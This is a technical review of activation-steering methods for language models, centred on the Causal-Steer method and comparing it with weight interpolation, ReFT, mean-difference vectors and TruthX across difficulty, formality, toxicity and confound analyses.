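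The results don't include scores for the unsteered model. RepE hardly changes difficulty in either direction, so its scores of 4.99 and 4.82 are probably close to the unsteered model's. If so, Causal-Steer raises difficulty by about 3.5 points and lowers it by about 2. On the same assumption, accuracy barely changes when Causal-Steer raises difficulty and falls by more than 1.5 points when it lowers difficulty.

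The obvious alternative to steering is to prompt the model for an easier or harder answer. An appendix lists prompting as a baseline for this task, but there are no results for it. The closest comparison uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the school grade a text suits from the length of its sentences and words. When Wang, Wu and colleagues prompted the same Qwen model with a few example answers, it averaged grade 6.8 for basic answers and 13.0 for advanced ones. Causal-Steer averages 10.7 and 22.8. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the questions were different. Still, prompting seems to work at least as well for simple text, while steering produces much denser difficult text. A grade of 22.8 is far beyond any school level and not obviously desirable.

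Wang and colleagues also varied α from −40 to 40 and describe the effect on difficulty and formality as approximately linear. They judge this from their plots and report no measure of fit. The plots also show that relevance and fluency stay high over a wide range of α and fall at the extremes.

### Lower quality on Llama

On Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward simple answers did much more damage.

| Method | Difficulty, up | Difficulty, down | Fluency, up | Fluency, down | Accuracy, up | Accuracy, down |
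|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, average | 6.62 | 1.97 | 6.91 | 4.89 | 5.53 | 4.01 |
| Weight interpolation | 6.63 | 2.96 | 8.28 | 9.29 | 8.15 | 7.26 |
| Causal-Steer | 7.22 | 1.92 | 8.34 | 6.58 | 7.44 | 4.06 |

Causal-Steer has the lowest difficulty score when steering down, but its accuracy is only 4.06, and its relevance falls to 6.88. The judge may well rate garbled or wrong answers as elementary, so part of the low difficulty score could come from broken text. Weight interpolation's answers are less simple but much more fluent and accurate, and most people who wanted a simple explanation would probably prefer them.

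This trade-off is common in steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that stronger control makes the target concept more likely but predictably makes the output less coherent and useful, whatever the steering method. Quality falls mainly when the shift pushes hidden states outside the region where the model generates valid text. The −20 answer about electric and magnetic fields fits this pattern.

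Comparing methods at only one strength each can therefore be misleading. Wang and colleagues do not report which coefficients they used for their main results or how they chose them. A fairer test would adjust the methods until their answers were equally accurate, then compare the difficulty of those answers. With a smaller α, Causal-Steer might match the accuracy of weight interpolation on Llama, but its answers would be less simple.

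### Weight interpolation and ReFT

Like Causal-Steer, weight interpolation starts from two LoRA adapters. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), who proposed it in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, train one adapter at each extreme of an attribute and blend their weights:

W = W₀ + αB₊A₊ + (1 − α)B₋A₋

Weight interpolation blends the weights of two copies of a model, such as a formal one and an informal one. At α = 1 the result is the formal copy, and at α = 0 it is the informal one. Blending the weights lets the shift in activations depend on the text, whereas Causal-Steer reduces the two copies to one fixed shift per layer. Wang and colleagues object that weight interpolation often needs parallel data. However, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis used non-parallel data, training their simple model on short children's stories and their complex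 model on chapters of novels.

The two papers also differ on values outside the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues report a catastrophic collapse in quality at values like −1 and 2. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that their attribute scores kept changing predictably down to about −1 and up to about 2, and became erratic beyond that. They used Llama 2 7B and story prompts, so both accounts may be right. Either way, the method can go only a little beyond its training examples.

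The more serious objection is that blended models imitate irrelevant features of the training answers. Weight interpolation gave answers of about 100 tokens, similar to the training data, while the other methods gave about 500. Causal-Steer's tuned copies learn from the same short answers, but its vector apparently doesn't shorten the output. This is some of the best evidence that extraction removes something unwanted. The 512-token limit complicates it, because an average near 500 suggests that many answers were cut off, as the trampoline answer seems to be, and we can't tell where the model would have stopped.

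*ReFT* (2024) introduced a family of methods that freeze the model and learn edits to its hidden states. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes the best-known version, LoReFT, as

h′ = h + u(wᵀh + b − uᵀh)

In the simplest case, u is a single unit vector. The hidden state's position along u is uᵀh, and the edit replaces it with a learned target, wᵀh + b. The edit therefore adds a different multiple of u to each hidden state, depending on how far uᵀh is from the target.

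Wang and colleagues found that ReFT worked in the direction it had learned but produced repetition and hallucinations when they reversed the sign. They attribute this to ReFT learning the residual between the base model and the training outputs instead of a true style vector. But Causal-Steer also measures a difference between the base model and a model tuned on the training texts, so this explanation doesn't distinguish the two methods.

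The formula suggests a simpler reason, assuming the edit used LoReFT or something similar. If the target is 3, the edit moves hidden states at 1 and 5 to 3. Reversing it moves the first to −1 and the second to 7, which pushes them apart instead of moving both toward the opposite style. A fixed vector moves every hidden state by the same amount, so reversing it at least gives a consistent shift the other way.

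The comparison for steering up is also unfair to ReFT. Its difficulty score of 4.11 apparently comes from an edit trained on simple answers and then reversed. A second edit trained on advanced answers might have done much better.

### Formality

Wang and colleagues also tested the formality vector on ELI5 questions. They told GPT-4.1 to give ordinary model output a formality score of 5. They also used a RoBERTa classifier to estimate the probability that a text is formal.

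| Method | Formality, up | Formality, down | Classifier, up | Classifier, down | Fluency, up | Fluency, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, average | 6.83 | 2.30 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 6.25 | 8.08 |
| RepE, average | 6.38 | 2.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 8.47 | 6.68 |
| ITI, average | 5.86 | 2.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 8.26 | 5.12 |
| Weight interpolation | 7.58 | 2.40 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 9.37 | 7.70 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.61 | 2.22 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 8.66 | 7.73 |

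Causal-Steer leads on both measures of formality and in both directions. The classifier's matching result matters because GPT-4.1 both helped prepare the training data and scored the results, so the vector could partly reflect what GPT-4.1 tends to rate as formal. A separately trained classifier is less likely to share that bias.

Causal-Steer beats the mean difference by more here than it does on difficulty. This is surprising, because paired texts cancel differences in topic and should suit the mean difference well, so the advantage must come from something other than removing topic. Perhaps tuning finds a direction that affects the model's output, whereas the mean difference finds one that separates input texts. The choice of steering strength could also explain part of the gap, but stronger steering would probably not have helped the mean difference, since its fluency is already only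 6.25 when steering up.

Wang and colleagues also used vectors from English data to steer answers to a German question about whether another financial crisis will come. They present the result as robust control across languages. The informal answer calls the next crisis a "Finanzspielzeug" (financial toy), and the formal one describes technology companies with huge beds full of money. The vectors clearly affect German text, but one question with such odd answers is weak evidence that they control formality in German.

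### Toxicity

The toxicity vector comes from APPDIA, a collection of offensive social media comments paired with inoffensive rewrites. Wang and colleagues used the vector to make Llama 2 7B Chat less toxic on two sets of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, one containing the most toxic prompts and the other a random sample. Perspective API, an online service, scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how well another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

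| Method | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, random prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.1807 | 0.0956 | 13.71 | 19.23 |
| Prompting | 0.1913 | 0.1008 | 59.98 | 18.32 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.0879 | 0.0622 | 21.29 | 6.08 |
| Causal-Steer | 0.0609 | 0.0520 | 12.95 | 8.18 |

On the toxic prompts, Causal-Steer lowers the score by 66%, from 0.1807 to 0.0609. The best competing method, GCAV-Output, which takes its direction from a classifier trained on hidden states, lowers it by 51%.

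The unsteered score probably does not come from the same experiment as the steered one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced GCAV in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, report the same toxicity and perplexity values for the unsteered model and for every method that Causal-Steer is compared with. Wang and colleagues follow that paper's set-up and seem to have copied its numbers. Any difference in how the two teams generated text, or a change in Perspective API between the two papers, would then count as an effect of steering. Zhang and colleagues also report average toxicity, while Wang and colleagues describe their measure as the maximum. The two-thirds fall in toxicity is probably too large to come from differences in set-up alone, but the lead over GCAV is less certain.

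A model can also score low on toxicity because it says little that is relevant. Zhang and colleagues tested a method called Arithmetic on the original Llama 2 7B, before chat training, and it had the lowest toxicity of all. They attribute this to outputs that were often short and irrelevant, such as "What?" and "Me too", and they excluded the method from the comparison because its perplexity was far too high. Wang and colleagues report no relevance scores for the toxicity task. The perplexity of 12.95 suggests that the outputs weren't complete gibberish, but it doesn't show that the steered model still responded to the prompt.

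### Human rankings

People also preferred Causal-Steer's answers. Three annotators compared answers to 50 questions from Causal-Steer, the averaged mean difference and weight interpolation, without knowing which method produced each answer. For each style, they picked the best and worst of the three answers based on fit to the style and overall quality.

| Method | Best, complex | Worst, complex | Best, simple | Worst, simple |
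|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation | 11.3% | 63.3% | 14.7% | 57.3% |
| CAA, average | 23.3% | 35.3% | 26.0% | 28.7% |
| Causal-Steer | 65.3% | 1.3% | 59.3% | 14.0% |

Each percentage is a share of 150 judgements, so annotators ranked Causal-Steer's complex answer last only twice. Even with only 50 questions, the standard error of the 65.3% is at most about 7 percentage points, far less than its 42-point lead over the mean difference.

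The annotators may have disliked weight interpolation partly because its answers were so much shorter. The mean difference's answers were about as long as Causal-Steer's, so that comparison is more informative. It is also the paper's most persuasive result, because GPT-4.1 rated the two methods' answers almost equal in difficulty and fluency on Qwen. The annotators may have responded to the better accuracy, or to qualities that GPT-4.1's four scores do not measure. Since they gave one overall judgement, we cannot tell how much the rankings reflect better control and how much they reflect better writing. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed.

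### Which steps matter

Wang and colleagues removed one step of the method at a time and repeated the difficulty test on Qwen. They also trained a single-sided variant by tuning one adapter on Scale's simple answers without a contrastive loss. They used its vector with a positive coefficient for simple answers and a negative one for complex answers.

| Version | Difficulty, up | Difficulty, down | Gap | Accuracy, up | Accuracy, down |
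|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.42 | 2.77 | 5.65 | 8.59 | 6.85 |
| No contrastive loss | 8.24 | 3.01 | 5.23 | 8.50 | 6.87 |
| No base-model subtraction | 7.90 | 2.85 | 5.05 | 7.95 | 6.67 |
| Last token instead of average | 4.26 | 4.73 | −0.47 | 7.28 | 8.24 |
| No principal-component filter | 8.18 | 2.81 | 5.37 | 8.27 | 5.20 |
| Ordinary mean instead of geometric median | 8.24 | 2.82 | 5.42 | 8.48 | 6.61 |
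| Single-sided variant | 8.40 | 2.80 | 5.60 | 8.56 | 6.76 |

Averaging over tokens is the only essential part of the method. With the last token alone, steering "up" gives slightly easier answers than steering "down", so the method no longer controls difficulty. Subtracting the base model's hidden state on the same text is the method's central idea, but on these data it widens the difficulty gap between "up" and "down" answers by only 0.6. Without it, the gap is 5.05, about the same as the 5.15 for the averaged mean difference.

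Removing the filter reduces quality more than control. When steering down without the filter, accuracy falls from 6.85 to 5.20 and fluency from 8.41 to 7.31, while difficulty hardly changes.

### How much the contrastive loss contributes

Removing the contrastive loss narrows the gap by 0.42, or 7%, and even that may overstate the loss's contribution. The single-sided variant also lacks the contrastive loss and is trained without difficult answers, yet its gap is 0.37 wider than that of the two-adapter version without the loss. A second adapter may make the vector worse unless it is trained with the contrastive loss, or differences of this size may just be noise.

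The published scores can't settle this. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score everything three times and left out the standard deviations because they were very small. But the model being tested always picks the most probable token, so its answers should be the same on every run. The spread among the three scores therefore mostly measures how consistently GPT-4.1 judges, and doesn't measure how much the results would change with other questions or another training run.

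If difficulty scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.14. Using the same questions for both versions would probably reduce this a little. The contrastive loss changes the two difficulty scores by 0.18 and 0.24, roughly one to two standard errors. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

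On Llama, the single-sided variant did better overall than the full method. It scored 7.81 when steering up and 2.16 when steering down, a gap of 5.65 compared with 5.30 for the full method. Its accuracy was also higher, at 7.94 versus 7.44 when steering up and 5.18 versus 4.06 when steering down. For difficulty, ordinary supervised tuning seems to produce nearly all of the steering effect, and the contrastive loss adds little or nothing.

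The loss might contribute more on other data. Its weight is only 0.05, and Scale's matched answers differ little in topic, so it has little to correct. If the easy answers were mostly about animals and the hard ones about physics, well-chosen negatives could help substantially. Nobody has run the ablation on such a dataset, so it is unknown whether the loss helps in the situation it was designed for.

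The single-sided variant is also the best support for the claim that Causal-Steer needs no parallel corpus, because it has no second set of texts to match. However, its training answers are unusually uniform, since the rules for Scale's basic answers require short sentences in the simple present tense and forbid passives, modal verbs and gerunds. A vector learned from them may partly encode sentence structure, and reversing it would then produce long, elaborate sentences as well as harder ideas. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly complains that researchers mostly test steering methods on datasets made for those methods and often leave out common benchmarks. Training a single-sided vector on ordinary children's textbooks and comparing it with a simple prompt would be a harder test.

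## What else the direction can carry

The same-text difference cancels the content of the text being read, but it keeps whatever else the adapter learned from its training answers, such as their usual topics, length and layout.

### A tilt that averaging cannot remove

In the two-axis example, suppose that tuning on mostly legal formal texts shifts every hidden state by (0.5, 0.2), whatever the text. A formal sports text moves from (1, −1) to (1.5, −0.8), and an informal law text from (−1, 1) to (−0.5, 1.2). The same-text difference is (0.5, 0.2) both times. Its cosine with the formality axis is

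0.5/√(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.93

which corresponds to an angle of 22 degrees. Averaging over a million texts gives the same 22 degrees. Balancing law and sports texts doesn't help either, because the shift no longer depends on what each text is about.

The informal copy corrects the tilt only if it has learned the same topic. If its training answers are also mostly about law, it shifts texts by (−0.5, 0.2), and reversing the sign of its differences makes the topic parts cancel. If they are mostly about sport, it shifts texts by (−0.5, −0.2), which becomes (0.5, 0.2) again when reversed, so the tilt remains. Using two copies therefore removes what the two training sets share but keeps how they differ, as the mean difference does.

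### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Real models do shift in this constant way. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six on a game of giving hints about a secret word. The last had trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

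They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states across the samples. Causal-Steer also compares hidden states on the same text, but here the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so any trace of that data in the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

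A technique called Patchscope translated the averaged difference into words. It inserted the difference into a prompt that pairs words with themselves, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", which led the model to name whatever the inserted vector resembled. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training data, depending on the model. The top tokens for the cat model included "cat" and "kitty".

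They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered unrelated prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model offered "a cozy cat coffee". Steering the false-fact and bad-advice models made their answers closely resemble the training data.

To measure how informative the traces were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Another language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. The researchers compared this agent with one that received only the models' ordinary answers.

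| What the agent saw | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher (broad subject) | Grade 4 or higher (details) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by leaning toward cake on every text. They tested this by replacing the part of the tuned hidden state that lies along the averaged difference:

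h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned

Here P projects onto the direction of the averaged difference and I is the identity matrix. This replacement worsened predictions of the training documents in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text, it improved two models' predictions, so the shift had been making those predictions worse. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, predicted web text slightly worse, but by about as much as when they replaced unrelated directions.

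Mixing ordinary web text into the training data was the most effective remedy. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents was enough to weaken the traces considerably, and with 40,000 web texts the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback. Removing the trace directions from the hidden states throughout training helped only a little.

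Most of these models were trained with LoRA. Retraining some of them by updating all the weights made the traces slightly stronger. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Tuning on food, biomedical or satellite images left traces of intermediate strength.

### How far this applies to contrastive adapters

Minder and colleagues do not describe any model trained with a contrastive loss, but their results probably still apply to Causal-Steer, which is trained mostly on next-token prediction. The mechanism may also explain why Causal-Steer works. The formal answers have formality in common, so a constant shift toward the training data is largely the shift the method is meant to learn. But the adapter can learn anything else those answers share in the same way.

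Whether the contrastive loss discourages this depends on the feature. GPT-4.1 prepared both the formal and the informal answers, so its turns of phrase are probably about equally common in both. Such a feature contributes nothing to the contrastive loss on average, so the sign reversal has to remove it. If a topic is more common in formal texts, the loss can reward or penalise the adapter for using it, depending on the choice of negatives.

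Causal-Steer has one advantage over the 33 models, because its training answers respond to many different questions and share no single subject. Its disadvantage is that it measures the formal adapter on formal texts, where any trace of the formal training data should be at least as strong as on unrelated text. Mixing in web text might therefore help less than it did for the false facts, since the adapter could learn to favor legal content only in formal texts, which are the ones being averaged.

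The steered model's answers were much longer than the training answers, which is reassuring. A more direct check would be to run the copies and the base model on unrelated web text and read the averaged difference in their activations with Patchscope. Words such as "furthermore" would suggest formality, and "plaintiff" would suggest law. Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned models, whereas Causal-Steer steers the base model, so their steering results don't settle the question.

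### When harder answers also become more formal

Wang and colleagues tested whether two vectors can work together by adding both to the MLP output z:

z′ = z + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Here v₁ is the formality vector, v₂ is the difficulty vector, and each coefficient ranges from −30 to 30. The formality and difficulty scores changed smoothly, but raising either coefficient tended to raise both scores. The paper shows this effect in heatmaps but does not quantify it.

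They attribute the overlap between difficulty and formality to a natural association between advanced content and formal language. Their formality samples, which explain why robots stand with bent knees, make this plausible. In the informal answer, bent knees keep "metal bones" from snapping, while in the formal one they reduce stress on "joints and musculature". "Musculature" is both more formal and harder. If the two attributes go together throughout the language, a difficulty vector that also raises formality is working correctly.

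But the overlap could also be a confound from the training data. The basic answers had to follow strict writing rules, so the difficulty vector may partly encode sentence complexity, which is also a mark of formality. Someone who wanted a technical but relaxed answer would then have to lower the formality coefficient to compensate.

The scoring may add to the correlation. GPT-4.1 is instructed to give higher formality scores for "sophisticated vocabulary" and "complex sentence structures", both of which are common in difficult answers, so the two scores could rise together even if the vectors were at right angles.

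The cosine between the difficulty and formality vectors would be a useful first measurement. If it is 0.3, adding 20 units of the difficulty vector also adds 6 units along the formality vector. If it is close to zero, the association between the two attributes must arise in later layers or in the scoring.

A high cosine could still reflect either an association in the model or a confound in the texts used to extract the vectors. To test this, one could extract a new difficulty vector from texts in which formality and difficulty vary separately, such as casual forum posts by physicists and formal museum labels for children. If the new vector no longer raised formality, the original overlap would have been a confound. If it still did, and human raters agreed, the association would more likely lie in the model.

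The German sample shows how easily formality and difficulty can be mistaken for each other. Its informal answer compares people who spend without thinking to kindergarten friends building a giant sandcastle, which is more childish than casual. The informal answer comes from α = 20 and the formal one from α = −20. These signs are the reverse of those in the English formality samples, but they match the difficulty samples, where positive values give simpler text. The sign may have changed between runs, or the sample may come from the difficulty vector.

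### Keeping the vector and changing the answer labels

A vector that carries a confound can look perfect on a test that contains the same confound. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided this by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the attribute is paired with in the test. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They computed mean-difference vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters and tested the same vectors.

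Suppose a vector pushes the model from "taboo" toward "expected" when C is the letter for "expected". If the letters are then reassigned so that A means expected and C means taboo, a vector that carries the meaning should favour A, while one that carries the letter should still favour C. The next table shows the average effects over three such contrasts and four models, measured as changes in the log-probability gap between two answers after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

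| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect following the old letters | Effect following the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original answer letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. When the letters are changed, the effect mostly follows the letter. Extracting the vector at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, reduced the letter effect by 98%.

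They also found the directions that most affect the model's preference between letters. Only 15.4% of the vector's squared length lay along these directions, but that part alone produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1%. A high cosine with the intended attribute is therefore weak evidence that the vector's effect comes from that attribute. In the vector (0.5, 0.2), topic accounts for 14% of the squared length, but it could account for much more of the change in the output if later layers respond strongly to topic.

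The outcome varied with the model and the task. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model classifies actions as bad, okay or good, the effect followed meaning under all five new assignments. In Qwen, the effect also followed meaning more than letters on NormBank when Gao and colleagues varied the label type and row order as well.

A vector's effect on multiple-choice answers also didn't predict its effect on free-text answers. The researchers applied published vectors to two Llama 2 chat models, had language models score the free-text answers, and checked a sample of the scores against human ratings. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in free text.

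Causal-Steer averages over free-text answers, so it avoids the problem with letters, but the same kind of test would work for topic. One can score texts along the vector (0.5, 0.2) by multiplying entry by entry and summing. Formal law texts score 0.7 and informal sports texts −0.7, a gap of 1.4. With the topics swapped, formal sports texts score 0.3 and informal law texts −0.3, a gap of 0.6. A pure formality vector would give the same gap both times. One could then steer answers to sports questions and count legal terms to see whether the vector's topic component affects what the model writes.

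### Whether separation reveals a confound

How clearly the positive and negative texts separate in the hidden states is a good guide to how well a vector will steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here μ is the mean difference, and Tr Σ₊ and Tr Σ₋ are the total variances within the positive and negative groups. They compared the ratio with steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer grows as the vector gets stronger. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models, the correlation was 0.76, or 0.74 after they controlled for either dataset or layer. The average cosine between individual pair differences and the vector predicted steerability almost as well.

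*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), an earlier study of 36 datasets, likewise found that steering was more reliable when the pair differences pointed in similar directions and the groups separated well along the vector. It also found that seven types of training prompt produced vectors that had distinct directions but worked about equally well. A low cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour therefore doesn't prove that one is faulty.

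To find out why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial hidden states with a known attribute direction. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. But the simulation had no systematic confound, because its other features were random noise drawn the same way for positives and negatives.

A confound can raise the ratio while making the vector less accurate. In the two-axis example with balanced topics, the mean difference is (2, 0) and topic has a variance of 1 in each group, so the ratio is 4/2 = 2. With the 80/20 split, the mean difference is (2, 1.2) and the variance falls to 0.64 in each group. The ratio rises to 5.44/1.28 = 4.25, although the vector is now 31 degrees off the formality axis. If all formal texts were about law and all informal ones about sport, the ratio would be infinite. High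 separation predicts that the vector will have a consistent effect, but not that it will change only the intended attribute.

### Separation that training creates

Contrastive training deliberately increases separation, but it is unclear whether this also improves steering. Both studies measured separation in unchanged models and used mean-difference vectors. They found correlations across datasets, but these do not show that increasing separation makes a model easier to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai leave open whether their findings extend to steering methods that involve optimisation.

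There is reason to doubt it. With balanced topics, the base model's ratio is 2. The tuned copy's ratio rises to 8 whether tuning doubles the formality values (16/2) or halves the topic values (4/0.5). Both changes give the same separation, but only doubling the formality values gives same-text differences that point along formality. Causal-Steer steers the base model, whose ratio is still 2 in both cases.

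Wang and colleagues do not report how well the styles separate in their tuned copies. The contrastive loss presumably increased the separation, but removing the loss weakened steering only slightly, which suggests that the extra separation contributed little to steering on those data.

Agreement among the same-text differences may be a better measure than separation in the tuned copy. In the doubling case, every formal text has the difference (1, 0), so agreement is perfect. In the halving case, the differences point in opposite directions and average to zero. A constant tilt doesn't lower agreement, though, since differences that all equal (0.5, 0.2) also agree perfectly.

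Another option is to measure how well the finished vector separates the base model's hidden states for formal and informal texts with balanced topics. If these states already differ along a direction, the base model's later layers are more likely to use it. One could train adapters with several contrastive weights and steer with each resulting vector to see which of these measures predicts successful steering.

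### Side effects

Confounds can also show up as unwanted changes in the steered model. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 15 measures. These cover how strongly the target concept appears, as well as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. For each side effect, they subtracted the steered model's score from the unsteered model's. They also tested each method at several steering strengths.

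Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. One of the stronger methods, A-PSR, raised concept expression on the 9-billion-parameter model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. Trained interventions tended to have better trade-offs than untrained ones. The target effect often persisted with prompts in other languages, but relevance and fluency declined more.

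Yang and colleagues did not evaluate Causal-Steer with their broad test suite. Causal-Steer's tests of difficulty and formality cover relevance, fluency, and either accuracy or tone, so they would not detect a change in bias or in willingness to answer harmful requests. The broader suite could reveal such changes, but a lower score doesn't by itself indicate a confound, because any large change to the activations can damage the text.

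As a control to help separate these causes, they shuffle the positive and negative examples into two random groups and compute the mean difference between them, which removes the link to the concept. An equivalent control for the single-sided version of Causal-Steer would be to train one adapter on a random mixture of basic and advanced answers, extract its vector and steer with it at the same strength. That vector should capture the layout and phrasing common to the training answers, but little about their difficulty. Any effect it shares with the real difficulty vector would come from those common features or from steering itself.

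## Contrastive training on the hidden states of an unchanged model

In Causal-Steer, next-token prediction trains the two tuned copies to pick up any pattern in the training answers. One alternative is to leave the model's weights unchanged, record its hidden states, and train a small separate network on them with a contrastive loss. This network isn't trained to predict text, so it is less likely to pick up phrasing. However, it represents the attribute in its own space, and steering requires a way to map from that space back to the model's hidden states.

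### A linear map that keeps syntax and drops meaning

In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used this approach to separate grammar from word meaning. They used the language model BERT to replace the content words in Wikipedia sentences one by one, producing sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" became "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created".

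The hidden states came from ELMo, an early language model, and stayed fixed. Training changed only a matrix F that maps the 2,048 numbers for each word to 75. The loss was a smooth version of the triplet loss, applied to pairs of words:

- **Anchor:** the difference between the mapped vectors of two words in a sentence.
- **Positive:** the same difference for the words in the same two positions of another variant.
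- **Negative:** the closest word pair in the batch that came from an unrelated sentence.

The closest unrelated pair often has similar words to the anchor, so the map can't rely on meaning to tell positives from negatives. After training, a word's nearest neighbour was the same word 28% of the time, down from 74%, and had the same grammatical role 70% of the time, up from 58%. A map trained on an ELMo with random weights reached only 46% on grammatical role, so most of the grammatical information came from the language model, not from training the map.

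Ravfogel and colleagues only wanted to read the hidden states, so they needed no way back. Steering with such a map would be harder. At least 1,973 independent directions in the hidden state have no effect on the 75 numbers. The smallest change to the hidden state that shifts those numbers by u is

Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹u

but adding any of the ignored directions gives the same u. The contrastive loss can't tell these options apart, although the model's later layers may respond to them very differently.

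### TruthX: two codes and a decoder

Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) solved this problem in *TruthX* with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from it. They wanted to make language models answer more truthfully. Their training data consisted of questions from the 817-question benchmark TruthfulQA, each paired with a truthful and an untruthful answer. They ran both answers through the model and recorded the attention and MLP outputs only at tokens that appear in both answers.

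Two encoders turn each recorded vector x into a semantic code s and a truthful code t, each with 1,024 numbers. The decoder combines them to reconstruct x:

x′ = Dec(s + Attn(s, t))

Attn is an attention operation in which the semantic code attends to the truthful code. Each code has its own contrastive loss, with a temperature of 0.1. The next table shows the examples for an anchor from a truthful answer. The roles are reversed for an anchor from an untruthful answer.

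| Code | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Tokens from all truthful answers | Tokens from all untruthful answers |
| Semantic | The same token in the untruthful answer | Other tokens from truthful answers |

The rule for choosing examples should affect the two codes differently. In the semantic code, the positive always differs from the anchor in truthfulness and the negatives always match it, so the loss penalizes encoding truthfulness. In the truthful code, every token appears equally often among the positives and the negatives, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes encoding word identity.

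A third loss makes the truthful code useful for editing. It swaps the truthful codes of the two versions of a token and trains the decoder to turn each version into the other. The full objective adds this editing loss to the reconstruction error and the two contrastive losses.

### From the truthful code back to hidden states

After training, the editing direction δ is the average truthful code of the truthful examples minus that of the untruthful ones. This is the ordinary mean difference, computed in the learned space. To apply it to a vector x during generation, TruthX decodes twice and subtracts:

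Δ = Dec(s + Attn(s, t + δ)) − Dec(s + Attn(s, t − δ))

x̂ = x + αΔ

Subtracting one decoding from the other cancels the errors they share, so those errors aren't added to x. Suppose x is (1, 1) and the two decodings are (1.5, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.7). Both get the second number wrong by 0.3, but this error cancels in the difference, so Δ is (1, 0). Replacing x with either decoding would have put the error into the model.

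Although δ is fixed, Δ varies from token to token because the decoder is nonlinear. For a small δ, Δ is roughly 2J(x)δ, where J(x) describes how the decoded vector changes with the truthful code at that token. In a 32-layer model, TruthX edits the ten attention and MLP outputs, out of 64, whose truthful codes best separate true from false answers.

### What TruthX achieved in 2024

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the share of answers rated both truthful and informative, computed as the product of the two rates, rose from 31.9% to 65.5%, compared with 32.4% for inference-time intervention. Across 13 models, all small by current standards, the average gain was 20 percentage points. The next table shows multiple-choice accuracy on Llama 2 7B Chat, including results for versions of the method with one part removed.

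| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 34.6% |
| TruthX | 54.2% |
| Direction reversed | 15.5% |
| Random direction in the truthful space | 35.0% |
| No contrastive losses | 34.6% |
| No editing loss | 45.4% |
| No semantic space | 43.7% |
| All tokens instead of shared tokens | 41.6% |

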